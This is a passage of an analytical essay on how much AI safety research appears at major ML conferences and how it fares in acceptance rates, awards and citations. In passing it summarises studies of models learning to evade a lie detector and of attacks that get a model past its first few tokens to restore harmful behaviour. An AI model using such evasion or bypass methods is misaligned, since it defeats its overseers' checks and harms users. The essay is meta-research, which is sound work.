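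These choices affect one of Silva's main conclusions. Silva counts 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total, on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk (the danger that AI helps someone make a biological weapon), and concludes that the field hardly publishes on the catastrophes used to justify it in public. The tracker has 101 papers in the same four subdomains, or 4.3%. These topics are rare in both counts, but their share is uncertain by a factor of about three.

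These 28 papers also shouldn't be treated as the field's whole output on catastrophic risk, because the published totals count each paper under only one subdomain. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the prize-winning study of models that learn to evade a lie detector, could count as interpretability, monitoring or deception. Silva's model could record a second subdomain, but the totals leave it out. An analyst interested in deception would need to search all the subdomains.

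The labels seem fairly steady within one study. When Silva gave a second language model the same prompt, it put 85% of papers in the same broad group of subdomains as the first model did, with a kappa of 0.83. Disagreement between the studies therefore probably comes more from their definitions than from careless classification.

Interpretability and monitoring fell from 55.9% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while subdomains concerned with attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The number of interpretability and monitoring papers still grew, from 19 to more than 400. The 2020 shares are based on only 34 papers, so labeling a few differently would change them a good deal. The tracker's early years also lean towards adversarial robustness rather than interpretability and monitoring.

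### Who writes them

The tracker's makers also checked the safety papers for connections to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for a list of these names, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text they could retrieve (16%) had one.

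Nine papers are too few for a percentage, since a single paper would move it by 11 points. A better baseline is all papers from before 2026. Over all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection. Excluding 2026 leaves around 450 of 1,350, or a third. On these numbers, the proportion in 2026 is about half the earlier one, though the tracker's makers call the decline slight.

Papers connected to the organisations that had specialised in safety research rose from five to 150 a year at these conferences, while safety papers without a connection rose from four to about 800. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside those organisations.

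The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. The list itself is a more serious limitation. A university group that has worked on safety for ten years counts as an outsider if nobody put it on the list, so "outside" doesn't necessarily mean "new to the subject".

The ranking of organisations depends on how one assigns credit. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Counting every paper with at least one affiliated author puts the companies first, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Mila's total is probably too high, because the classifier applied looser criteria to organisations that aren't companies. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements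 of the most papers, 120, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with ten.

Trends by author country are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI counted 788 responsible-AI papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024, then 394 and 812 in 2025. China may well have moved ahead, since it also leads in AI publications overall. But the American count fell by exactly half while the total rose by 19%, which is reason to suspect a change in how papers were counted, at least until someone repeats the count.

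### What a share can't show

A share of accepted papers measures how much safety research the conferences publish. It doesn't show whether reviewers favour the topic, because it combines their decisions with those of the authors who chose what to submit. If *u* is safety's share of submissions, *a*ₛ the acceptance rate for safety papers and *a* the acceptance rate for all papers, then

safety's share of accepted papers = *u* × *a*ₛ / *a*.

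The 8.3% share for 2026 is consistent with very different acceptance rates for safety papers, depending on how many were submitted. If the overall acceptance rate was 27.4%, as at ICLR that year, reviewers accepted safety papers at that same rate if they made up 8.3% of submissions, but accepted only 19% of them if they made up 12%, and 38% if they made up 6%.

The growth in the share is more informative. Overall acceptance rates at the tracker's three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%. If reviewers accepted safety papers at the normal rate in 2019, then accepting every safety paper in 2026 would have raised the share at most fivefold, but it grew about 25-fold. Reviewers could account for all of that growth only if they had accepted safety papers at a fifth of the normal rate in 2019 and rejected none in 2026. So most of the rise must come from authors submitting more safety papers.

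Reviewers could still have become much kinder or harsher over that time. A topic can grow quickly even while reviewers reject its papers more often than others, as long as enough people keep submitting.

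## Comparing acceptance rates for safety papers with the rest

Finding out whether reviewers reject safety papers more often than others requires knowing which safety papers they rejected. Silva's collection and the tracker leave out rejected papers, so most of the evidence comes from ICLR, which publishes its rejections.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of papers near the acceptance threshold, likewise uses only ICLR and leaves out venues that don't publish their rejections. NeurIPS lets authors choose whether to publish their reviews, and those whose papers are rejected rarely do. When Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their ICLR study on NeurIPS 2024, they found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and 268 rejected ones. Those records would give an acceptance rate of 94%, but they estimate that NeurIPS rejects about four papers for each one it accepts. They drew no conclusion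 about NeurIPS, and it remains unknown whether it treats topics as ICLR does.

### Which submissions to count

Even with every rejection on record, the rate depends on what one divides by.

| Papers counted | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All valid submissions | 3,704 of 11,603 (31.9%) | 5,355 of 19,525 (27.4%) |
| Papers with enough reviews, including those withdrawn later | 32.2% | 5,355 of 18,790 (28.5%) |
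| Papers that received a decision | 3,704 of 8,629 (42.9%) | 5,355 of 13,763 (38.9%) |

The first row for 2025 comes from ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) and the middle row from Xu and colleagues. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) gives 8,629 as the total for that year's submissions, a figure that must leave out withdrawn papers. That study puts ICLR's acceptance rate at 30–40% over the years, while *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* puts it at 26–33% for every year since 2018.

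The choice of denominator matters most when authors in one field withdraw more readily than authors in another. Suppose two topics each receive 1,000 submissions and 280 acceptances, but authors withdraw 150 papers in the first and 350 in the second. The conference accepted 28% of all submissions in both topics. But it accepted 33% of the papers that received a decision in the first topic and 43% in the second, so it appears to favor the second topic only because authors withdrew more papers there.

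The middle row is probably the best basis for comparing topics. It includes papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, but excludes those that reached too few reviewers to show how reviewers see the topic.

### How acceptance varies between topics

Xu and colleagues grouped ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics by the wording of their titles and abstracts. A paper could belong to several topics. Among the 146 topics with at least 250 papers, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for a topic labelled "recognition" to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for rebuilding three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The average over all papers was 30.4%. About seven of the 146 topics would differ significantly from the average by chance, but 59 did, and 19 still did after the strictest of the three corrections the researchers applied.

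More surprisingly, Xu and colleagues report that among papers with an average reviewer rating of about 5.0, the five most favoured topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6%, compared with 6.6% for the five least favoured. They warn that this eightfold difference is the largest they observed and not a typical one.

Another reason for caution is that the comparison pools six years of raw scores, and a 5.0 didn't mean the same thing in each year. According to Paper Copilot, accepted papers averaged 6.43 in 2025 and 5.39 in 2026, when ICLR restored the scores from before the authors' replies. If the scores of accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers follow bell curves with the means and spreads that Paper Copilot reports, a paper at 5.0 had about an 8% chance of acceptance in 2025 and a 52% chance in 2026. Those figures are close to the lowest and highest that Xu and colleagues found across topics.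 A topic with most of its papers in 2026 would therefore look favoured, and one that peaked earlier would look neglected, even if area chairs treated both alike.

Xu and colleagues also give figures for 2026 alone, which avoid this problem. At a score near 5.0, the typical gap in acceptance rates between two topics was 6.2 percentage points, and the gap between topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3. Luck could account for much of that, because chance alone would spread the rates about as widely if a typical topic had 70 papers at that score.

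Better evidence comes from a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. Xu and colleagues first predicted acceptance from the score, with a separate curve for each year. Adding the 146 topics then improved the prediction slightly. The test statistic was 180.4, and if topic made no difference, it would average about 146 and be this high just under 3% of the time. That is modest evidence from nearly 49,000 papers. It suggests that area chairs treat papers with equal scores a little differently depending on their topic, but that most of the gap between topics comes from the scores.

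A topic's newness seems to affect acceptance too. Xu and colleagues picked ten topics that had at most five papers in 2023 and then grew quickly, such as using language models as judges, and ten older topics that had grown slowly or shrunk, such as transfer learning. The conference accepted 40.5% of papers on the new topics in 2025 and 32.5% in 2026, compared with 27.5% and 24.6% for the older ones. Several subdomains of safety research, such as monitoring and the study of deceptive models, have also grown from almost nothing. If they had high acceptance rates, the reason might only be that reviewers like new topics, and the advantage could shrink as the topics age.

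A single year is also a poor guide. The acceptance rate for papers on learning from graphs was 4.9 points above the conference average in 2024 and 5.9 points below it in 2026.

### The missing rate for safety papers

No published analysis of ICLR seems to report an acceptance rate for safety papers alone. Xu and colleagues don't discuss one for alignment, interpretability, red-teaming or any other safety subdomain. The nearest topic with a figure is hallucination mitigation, or stopping language models from making things up. ICLR accepted 41.0% of 39 such papers in 2025 and 28.7% of 108 in 2026, compared with overall averages of 32.2% and 28.5%. The 2025 figure has a standard error of eight percentage points because the sample is so small. Under Silva's definition, most of this work would probably count as reliability rather than safety.

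Xu and colleagues report that three of the areas authors could pick when submitting in 2024, including one they shorten to "Societal/Fairness", showed "the most extreme disadvantages". They caution that unclear definitions may explain part of this, and they give no acceptance rate for Societal/Fairness.

*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a system that uses a language model to rank papers, but it also compares the model's choices with those of the human reviewers in each of ICLR's 20 areas for 2024. The conference accepted 30% of papers under societal considerations, about the same as in robotics (32%) and optimisation (31%). The rate for all papers in the data was 31.2%, counting withdrawals as rejections. Learning theory had a much higher rate, at 50%.

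The two accounts of the same area in the same year disagree. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) lists 535 papers in the area, enough to estimate its acceptance rate to within about four percentage points. By Zhang and colleagues' figure, the area did no worse than average. The "disadvantage" that Xu and colleagues mention may refer to something other than the acceptance rate, such as the score a paper needed. Until someone publishes the numbers behind it, the claim is weak evidence that reviewers disfavour safety.

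Even a precise acceptance rate for this area would be a poor measure of how often safety papers are accepted, because the area also includes fairness and privacy. Later submission forms added alignment to the area's name, but one 2026 submission in it is about training a model across many devices without collecting their data, which is unrelated to misaligned AI.

Let *w* be the proportion of an area's papers that are about safety, *a*ₛ their acceptance rate and *a*ₒ the rate for the other papers in the area. The area's rate is then

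*w* × *a*ₛ + (1 − *w*) × *a*ₒ.

An area's acceptance rate doesn't show whether safety papers were accepted as often as the others. If half the submissions are about safety and the area's rate is 30%, the conference may have accepted 30% of each kind, or 20% of the safety papers and 40% of the others, or the reverse.

Authors can also submit safety papers under other subject areas, and Xu and colleagues say that researchers already choose labels with their chances of acceptance in mind. If safety authors do this, the papers left under the safety label aren't a representative sample of safety research.

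Nobody seems to have counted the safety papers submitted to ICLR 2026, so their acceptance rate can only be estimated roughly, and the estimate depends on which subject areas they were submitted under. A forum user posting as root, in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, counted 1,512 submissions in the alignment and fairness area, or 7.7% of the total, and 689 in explainable AI. The tracker found that safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML that year. If that share held at ICLR alone, it accepted about 445 safety papers. If there were as many safety submissions as alignment and fairness submissions, ICLR accepted about 29% of them, slightly more than the 27.4% for all submissions. If there were as many as in both areas together, it accepted about 20%. The true number of safety submissions could be below 1,512 or above 2,201.

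### How to isolate the safety papers

Anyone with a safety classifier and ICLR's public records could do the count. They would first collect every submission that reached review, whatever its area or outcome, and run the same classifier over all of them. A copy of the 2026 submissions on Hugging Face contains titles, abstracts and reviews but not decisions, so an analyst would have to match it with a separate record of decisions.

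The classifier's input should be each abstract as first submitted, without the acceptance decision. Authors may revise an accepted paper's abstract before publication, and if reviewers asked them to tone down or explain a safety claim, the final wording would depend on the decision.

The next step is to compare acceptance rates within each year, because ICLR accepted a smaller percentage of papers in 2026 than in earlier years, and safety papers are concentrated in recent years. If all of a topic's papers were from 2026 and were accepted at that year's average rate, the topic's rate would be 28.5%, about two points below the 30.4% for the whole period, and it would wrongly look disfavoured.

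A logistic model then adds the score. For a paper submitted in year *y* with mean score *S*, the model predicts the probability of acceptance *p* as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *f*ᵧ(*S*) + *δ* × safety,

where *f*ᵧ is a curve that links scores to decisions in that year, and "safety" is 1 for safety papers and 0 for the rest. The term on the left is the logarithm of the odds. The number of interest is *δ*. If it is zero, safety papers fare like other papers with the same score in the same year. If it is −0.4, their odds of acceptance are about two thirds of what they would otherwise be, so a paper with an even chance drops to 40%, and one with a 10% chance drops to about 7%.

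Each year needs its own curve relating scores to acceptance, because the meaning of a score changes so much between years, especially in 2026. A curve is still needed when the analysis covers only borderline papers. *Bias at the Borderline* studied 10,416 papers in a band around the threshold, and the chance of acceptance rose from about 12% at the bottom of the band to 86% at the top.

The analyst should fit the model twice, once with the score *S* and once without it. With the score, *δ* measures only what area chairs do after the reviews are in. If reviewers mark safety papers down, *S* already includes that penalty and *δ* can be zero. On the bell-curve estimate for 2026, a paper at 5.0 had a 52% chance of acceptance and one at 4.5 had a 26% chance. Reviewers who took half a point off every safety paper could therefore halve a borderline paper's chances. The model without the score would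 show this whole gap, but the model with it would show equal treatment.

Neither version can show that a gap is unfair. Safety submissions may be better or worse than average, and equal scores don't guarantee equal quality, as Xu and colleagues stress. Comparing safety papers with papers on other topics that grew as fast, as well as with the whole conference, would help because it removes any advantage that comes from being new.

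With around 1,500 safety submissions in 2026, the overall acceptance rate for safety papers would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gap of three or four points would stand out. Single subdomains have too few submissions to detect anything but a very large difference. If the submissions had the same mix as the tracker's accepted papers, only about 22 would be on scheming and deception, with a standard error near ten points. An analyst would have to pool several years or subdomains to find smaller differences.

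### Orals and awards

If safety papers got their proportionate share of the 224 orals at ICLR 2026, roughly 19 would be on safety, though the number could easily be four higher or lower by chance. There seems to be no published count of safety orals for any year, but the lists of orals are public and short enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

The best-known safety oral, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by Qi, Panda and colleagues, is from the year before and won one of the three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR (2025). Its reviewers' scores averaged 9.5, compared with 7.79 for the average oral that year. The paper proposes that several known weaknesses share one cause, which is that training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of its answers. An attack that gets the model past its usual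 opening can therefore bring back the harmful behaviour, and further training on harmless data can undo the refusals. Qi and colleagues also showed that extending the effect deeper into the answer made models more robust to some common attacks, and they designed a training objective that protects the first tokens during later training.

ICLR honoured no safety paper in 2026. Kamath and colleagues chose a theoretical paper on what transformers (the standard design for language models) can express compactly, a study of language models in long conversations, and a mathematical improvement to a training algorithm. The conversation study found that performance fell by 39% on average when users revealed what they wanted over several turns. That counts as reliability under most of the definitions in use, but it might count as safety under ETO's.

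This absence shouldn't count for much, because a single committee member could eliminate a paper. In the first round, each member took three candidates, consulted experts on them, and could normally advance at most one. Seven of the twelve members advanced none.

At the 2026 ICML awards, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues gave an honourable mention to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the lie-detector study. They praised its usable finding that deception decreases when a strong penalty for triggering the detector is combined with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Their one criticism was that its language about honesty and deception could seem "somewhat anthropomorphic". Reviewers will probably raise the same objection to other papers on deceptive models.

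ICML's program chairs drew their 53 candidates from all eight of the conference's subject areas "to compensate for differences in standards across areas". So they also think that scores from different areas aren't comparable, and their correction made each area more likely to have a candidate.

ICLR 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 gave awards or honourable mentions to 16 main-programme papers, two of them on safety. If safety papers were honoured in proportion to their share of accepted papers, about 1.2 of the 16 would be expected to be on safety, and two or more would occur by chance about a third of the time. The awards are therefore no evidence that committees favour or avoid safety research.

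The awards are more informative about the kind of safety work that wins. Both papers give a general account of why a safety method fails, test it on real models and end with a remedy that other researchers can try. Papers that mainly argue a position have won in ICML's separate category for position papers. Ball and Hackemann's paper on censorship won in 2026, and AIhub, a site that covers AI research, lists *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* as one of two winners in 2025. Silva's definition would probably exclude the 2025 paper, since it covers harms to workers only if they come from misalignment, misuse or loss of control. Four papers are too few to establish a preference, but anyone who trains a system on awards should record the category as well as the topic.

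### Workshops

Workshops are smaller meetings, usually on one theme, that are held alongside a conference and often accept unfinished work. ICLR accepted 40 of 135 valid workshop proposals in 2026, or 30%, which is close to its acceptance rate for conference papers. But that figure covers proposals to hold a workshop, so it doesn't show how hard it was to get a paper into one.

The chairs also tried to avoid having many workshops on the same topics. Safety proposals may therefore have competed mostly with one another, so the number accepted is a poor measure of how many were good.

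Only a workshop's organisers know how many papers they rejected, and no such figure seems to be public for any safety workshop. Without it, counting a workshop paper as a fraction of a conference paper, say a third or a half, would be a mistake, because the right fraction could be close to zero for one workshop and close to one for another. A dataset can label these papers as workshop papers and leave them out of the comparison of acceptance rates.

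## Comparing citations to safety papers with the rest

The best-known averages suggest that safety papers are cited much more than other AI papers. In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported an average of 33 citations per article across about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, against 16 for AI articles in general. A year later, ETO repeated the comparison for 2018 to 2023, and the safety average fell to 28 while the general average stayed at 16. The drop is probably due in part to a surge of articles in 2023, which had had little time to collect citations.

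These averages use ETO's broad definition of safety, so we can learn little from them about alignment research in particular. They are also out of date. In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to articles from 2019 to 2024. The new tables give averages by country and company, which allows a closer comparison.

| Authors' country or employer | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
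|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| Tencent | 73.6 | 65.6 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 |
| Nvidia | 61.2 | 102.7 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 |

Safety articles are ahead in all nine countries that appear in both ETO tables, but by only about 10% in Britain. Some of the overall lead comes from geography. American authors worked on 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, and American articles get more citations than most. Pooling the nine countries gives averages of 38 for safety and 24 for AI as a whole. If the AI articles had the same mix of countries as the safety articles, their average would be 27, and safety's lead would shrink from 59% to 39%. (An article with authors in two countries counts twice here, so these are rough figures.)

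Results vary by company. At Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Baidu, safety articles had fewer citations on average than the company's AI articles in general. But Meta's gap totals about 5,200 citations across 124 safety articles, and one very highly cited paper could have closed it.

### Why the mean misleads

Suppose ten safety papers have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 260 citations, and ten other papers have 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 28 and 40. These numbers are invented, but their means, 33 and 16, match ETO's first pair.

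| Measure | Safety papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33 | 16 |
| Mean without the top paper | 7.8 | 13.3 |
| Median | 7 | 13.5 |
| Geometric mean | 9.0 | 12.6 |

Safety papers have twice the mean citation count of the rest and about half the median. Their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the counts and then converts back, is also lower, because taking logarithms shrinks the difference between a paper with 260 citations and one with 20. The safety mean of 33 has a standard error of about 25, which is larger than the gap between the two means.

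Another way to compare them is to pair every safety paper with every other paper and see which has more citations. The safety paper wins 31 of the 100 pairs, loses 66 and ties three. Cliff's delta expresses this as a single number,

*δ* = (wins − losses) / pairs,

which is −0.35 here. It would be 0 if neither group tended to win.

Something similar happens in real data. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, collected papers on tricking chatbots into harmful answers, on hiding instructions in the text a model reads (prompt injection), and on hallucination. The 31 papers that introduced a benchmark averaged 30.6 citations, and the 382 that didn't averaged 47.8. Yet when papers from the two groups were compared in pairs, the benchmark paper had more citations slightly more often than the other paper did (delta = 0.13), though the difference could be due to chance. Three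 safety researchers who told the study's survey they were unsure which kind was more influential described much the same pattern, in which non-benchmark work had a higher upper bound but also a very low lower bound.

The 382 papers are those that didn't introduce a benchmark. They include attacks and defences whose evidence is a test score, so that result isn't necessarily good news for conceptual research.

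A few papers usually receive much of the citation total. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) examined 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference and found that the top 1%, or about ten papers, had 27% of all citations. Nominees for the best-paper prize were later cited no more than the rest, so the organisers could not have picked out the top papers in advance.

ETO doesn't publish medians, but its tables allow a partial check on whether a few famous articles explain safety's lead. They list the most-cited tenth of each year's articles separately. About 13% of the articles by Chinese authors are in that group, both for safety and for AI as a whole, and they account for about two thirds of the citations in each case. Without them, safety articles average 14 citations and AI articles average 8.5. So at least for Chinese authors, the lead doesn't depend on a few highly cited articles, although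 the figures could still favour safety for other reasons.

The mean is still the right number for calculating total citations, because multiplying it by the number of papers gives the total. That is why it is the *c* in the chain from possible projects to citations. The median is more useful for seeing how a typical safety paper fares, and each paper's percentile among comparable papers is better still. In the invented example, the safety papers have an average percentile of 32.5 among the others, counting ties as half, where 50 would mean equal standing.

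### Matching by age

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so Chu and colleagues divide each paper's count by the number of days since its release. In their survey, 25 of the 42 safety researchers thought this was the best measure of a paper's influence. It assumes citations arrive at a steady rate, so a paper that gets most of its citations in its second year will look weak in its first.

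*MIRAI* (2026), a study of predicting which papers will have high impact, instead counts the citations each paper gets in its first *n* years, so that papers of different ages are compared over equal periods. It then takes the logarithm to reduce the effect of extreme counts. This method excludes papers too recent to have *n* years of citations. With a two-year window, an analyst working in October 2026 could use at most the tracker's papers up to 2024, which are 585 of its 2,328 safety papers, and the fastest-growing subdomains would almost disappear.

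Using equal citation windows doesn't make every subject comparable either, because some fields cite newer work than others. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that among papers published in 2025, those on reward models cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, while those on evaluation metrics cited work that was 5.0 years old. A one-year window would therefore favor reward model papers.

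Growth also raises citation counts, even if nobody's opinion of the papers changes. Suppose each paper published in a field this year cites *k* of the papers the field published last year. If the field published *N*₁ papers last year and *N*₂ this year, last year's papers receive on average

*k* × *N*₂ / *N*₁

citations each. The tracker has 101 safety papers from 2023 and 370 from 2024. With *k* = 3, the 2023 papers would get 11 citations each from the following year's safety papers. All papers at the same conferences grew only from 6,619 to 8,905, so the same habit would give the average paper four. A field that nearly quadruples in a year can therefore look unusually influential simply because many more people are writing in it.

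### Matching by field and author

A paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards) should probably be compared with other papers on language models from the same year. Some other areas of AI gather citations more slowly, so a lead over AI papers as a whole might come from the topic of language models rather than from the safety work. Choosing the field labels is difficult, however. *MIRAI* rejects Semantic Scholar's fields as too coarse. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) ranks language-processing papers within topic and year, but warns that this reduces differences between fields without removing them, that each paper gets only one main topic, and that estimates can change with the set of papers used for comparison.

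Topic labels can also be too narrow. If the topic is "jailbreak defence", safety papers are compared only with other safety papers, so their average percentile will be about 50 whatever the wider field thinks of safety. A developer who assembles matched pairs as training data must also choose how narrow to make the topics.

Average citations can differ as much between subdomains of safety as they do between safety and other research in ETO's data. Based on Chu and colleagues' averages, the 33 non-benchmark papers on prompt injection had about 20 citations each, while those on jailbreaks and hallucination had about 50. The gap is just as wide in citations per day, so the papers' ages don't explain it. Any average for safety research will therefore depend heavily on which subdomains it includes.

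Citations also vary with who wrote the paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. A company paper was also several times as likely to be among the top 1% by citations, even after allowing for its topic. Among the benchmark papers that Chu and colleagues studied, citations per day correlated at 0.71 with the h-index of the best-known author. (An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) Neither result shows whether famous authors attract citations by reputation or by writing better papers.

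In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected, company authorship alone would give safety papers only a small lead in citations. Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. If safety papers were cited as often as other papers from the same kind of institution, they would average about 42 citations and the others about 38.

Reviewers' selection could also affect citation counts. If a conference held safety papers to a higher standard, the few it accepted would tend to be stronger and might well earn more citations than the average accepted paper. Accepted safety papers could therefore be highly cited even if reviewers treated safety submissions harshly.

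### Preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts

Citation counts depend on databases, which omit much of what safety researchers write. Strauss and colleagues started from OpenAlex, a free index of research, and found that it had no papers from Anthropic. They collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' websites and took the citation counts from Google Scholar.

Even then, they missed about 13,000 citations to the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's preferences between answers. Their data included an earlier version of the paper, but with no citation count. OpenAI's credited papers had 17,709 citations in total, an average of 278 per paper. Including the missing citations would raise the average above 470.

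Preprints can also skew the comparison. In the Brazilian study, among papers at least three years old, those also posted on a preprint server had a median of 10 citations, and the rest had a median of 4. Posting may bring readers, but authors may also be more likely to post their best work. Either way, if most of the safety papers are on a preprint server and many of the others aren't, the difference in citations would partly reflect posting as well as subject.

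Forum posts matter most for conceptual work. A post that proposes a threat model may have no entry in the database, so the database can't count citations to it. If a conference paper makes the same argument, the database will count citations from other papers but may miss the discussion on the forum, so the paper can look neglected even though safety researchers discuss it often.

Including posts as cited works is reasonable if the analyst reports them separately, because nobody reviewed them and they have no natural comparison group at a conference. Counting citations *from* posts is riskier because it would add many citations to safety papers and hardly any to papers on, say, image compression, whose authors don't use the same forums.

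### Citations from inside and outside the field

Safety researchers mostly cite the work they build on, so a safety paper may have a high citation count only because the field is active. Citations from outside the field are a better measure of recognition by machine learning at large, and growth in the number of safety papers doesn't inflate them in the same way.

*Whose fairness?* (2026) shows how to make the separation for research on bias in AI. It counts each paper's citations twice, once from everywhere, using OpenAlex, and once from the other papers in its own collection of 692. Subjects ranked in nearly the same order on both counts. The main exception was work on language models, which ranked higher when only citations from the collection were counted. That count is probably too low in general, because no collection contains the whole field.

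For safety research, an analyst could run the same classifier on the citing papers. The results would depend on what the classifier counts as safety. Excluding interpretability, for example, would remove a large part of the field's apparent insularity, because citations between interpretability papers would no longer count as citations within safety. It would help to run the same calculation for other subjects of similar size, since most specialists cite one another. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports more insularity among papers funded by large technology companies, so any insularity in safety research would not be unique.

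### A few well-known safety papers

Methods for training on preferences can spread widely. InstructGPT had 13,000 citations, according to Strauss and colleagues (2025). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a later method that doesn't need a separate reward model, had 964, according to slides on *Direct Preference Optimization* from July 2024. By March 2026, DPO ranked second among NeurIPS 2023 papers on Paper Digest, a commercial site that ranks papers by citations in research and patents (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). HarmBench, a standard test of how well attacks on language models work and how well the models refuse, ranked seventh among ICML 2024 papers on the same site (*Most Influential ICML 2024 Paper*, 2026).

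At least two kinds of safety work can therefore reach the top of a mainstream conference by citations. These examples can establish little more than that, because they were chosen for having succeeded and don't show how often the typical paper on preference training or red-teaming is cited. The ranks come from different conferences and include patents, and the two counts are from different years. Many people who cite InstructGPT or DPO are trying to make a chatbot more useful and have no particular interest in safety.

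The examples include no interpretability or conceptual papers. To add one of each fairly, an analyst would have to look up the citation counts of all five papers in the same database on the same day. Even then, a well-known conceptual paper would be unrepresentative, as InstructGPT is.

A better test would rank safety papers by citations among all papers accepted at the same conference in the same year. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) has already ranked NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024 by citations within each year, using OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, to compare how readable the top and bottom tenths are. Combining these ranks with the tracker's safety labels would make this test possible, but nobody seems to have done it.

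Such a test would be fairly precise for the field as a whole. If safety papers were cited like any others, the average percentile of the tracker's 370 papers from 2024 would be 50 with a standard error of 1.5, so even a gap of four points would stand out. The standard error would be five points for the tracker's 34 papers on scheming and deception and almost ten for its nine papers on control, so only a very large difference would be detectable in those areas.

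## Finding out why conceptual and non-benchmark safety work is rare at the venues

Almost every safety paper at the large conferences relies on a test score. Silva used a language model to identify the methods and kinds of evidence in each paper from the abstracts of 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 AI ethics papers. A paper can count in several rows of this table.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
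|---|---|---|
| Metrics computed automatically | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 safety papers in six years ran a human study, 17 drew on a system already in use, and nine audited such a system. These are small numbers for a field concerned with how people can keep control of machines. Silva's collection has 113 papers on scalable oversight, which involves human supervisors. Even if all 24 human studies were on that subject, nearly four in five of the 113 papers would not have run one.

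Some of the contrast between safety and ethics papers may come from where they appear. About 34% of the ethics papers come from three specialist ethics conferences, compared with 3% of the safety papers. Those conferences published roughly 1,450 ethics papers, so they could account for all of the roughly 440 ethics papers that ran a human study. Someone would have to repeat the comparison without those conferences to show what the mainstream venues accept.

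The published results don't count conceptual papers, although Silva's coding scheme has entries for "argument only", "formal proof" and "conceptual or legal analysis". The other figures give an upper limit. If 93.8% of safety papers use automated metrics, about 135 don't, and these include every paper without a measured result. They also include papers that relied only on human judgement or on a language model as the judge, so the number of conceptual papers is probably well below 135.

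The closest category to conceptual work is agent foundations, with 37 papers. Adding policy, strategy and AI welfare brings the total to 65, or 3% of safety papers. This estimate is loose because an agent foundations paper may include a simulation, and Silva would file a conceptual argument about deceptive models under deception. Silva plans to release the labels, and a direct count would then take a few minutes.

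### Four possible reasons

Conceptual work could be rare because researchers seldom submit it, reviewers reject it, little of it exists, or it is too new to have reached the proceedings. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by labelling preprints, forum posts and submissions with the same scheme as the accepted papers. In this table, "high" and "low" describe the percentage of safety work that is conceptual.

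| Reason | Preprints and forum posts | Submissions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom submitted | High | Low | Ordinary |
| Often rejected | High | High | Low |
| Little exists | Low | Low | Ordinary |
| Too new | High only in the last year or two | Rising | Ordinary |

The reasons can also combine. Authors who expect rejection may not submit, and the record would then match the first row even though the cause is in the second. Only they know why they didn't submit, so the analyst would also need to ask them.

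Conceptual safety work may be rare at the venues because it is seldom submitted. Much safety research stays on preprint servers and forums, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it is conceptual. The best evidence on submissions comes from position papers, which argue for a view. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports that NeurIPS received 657 in 2025, the first year it invited them. It received 969 the next year. Researchers do write arguments when a conference asks for them, although these papers cover all of machine learning.

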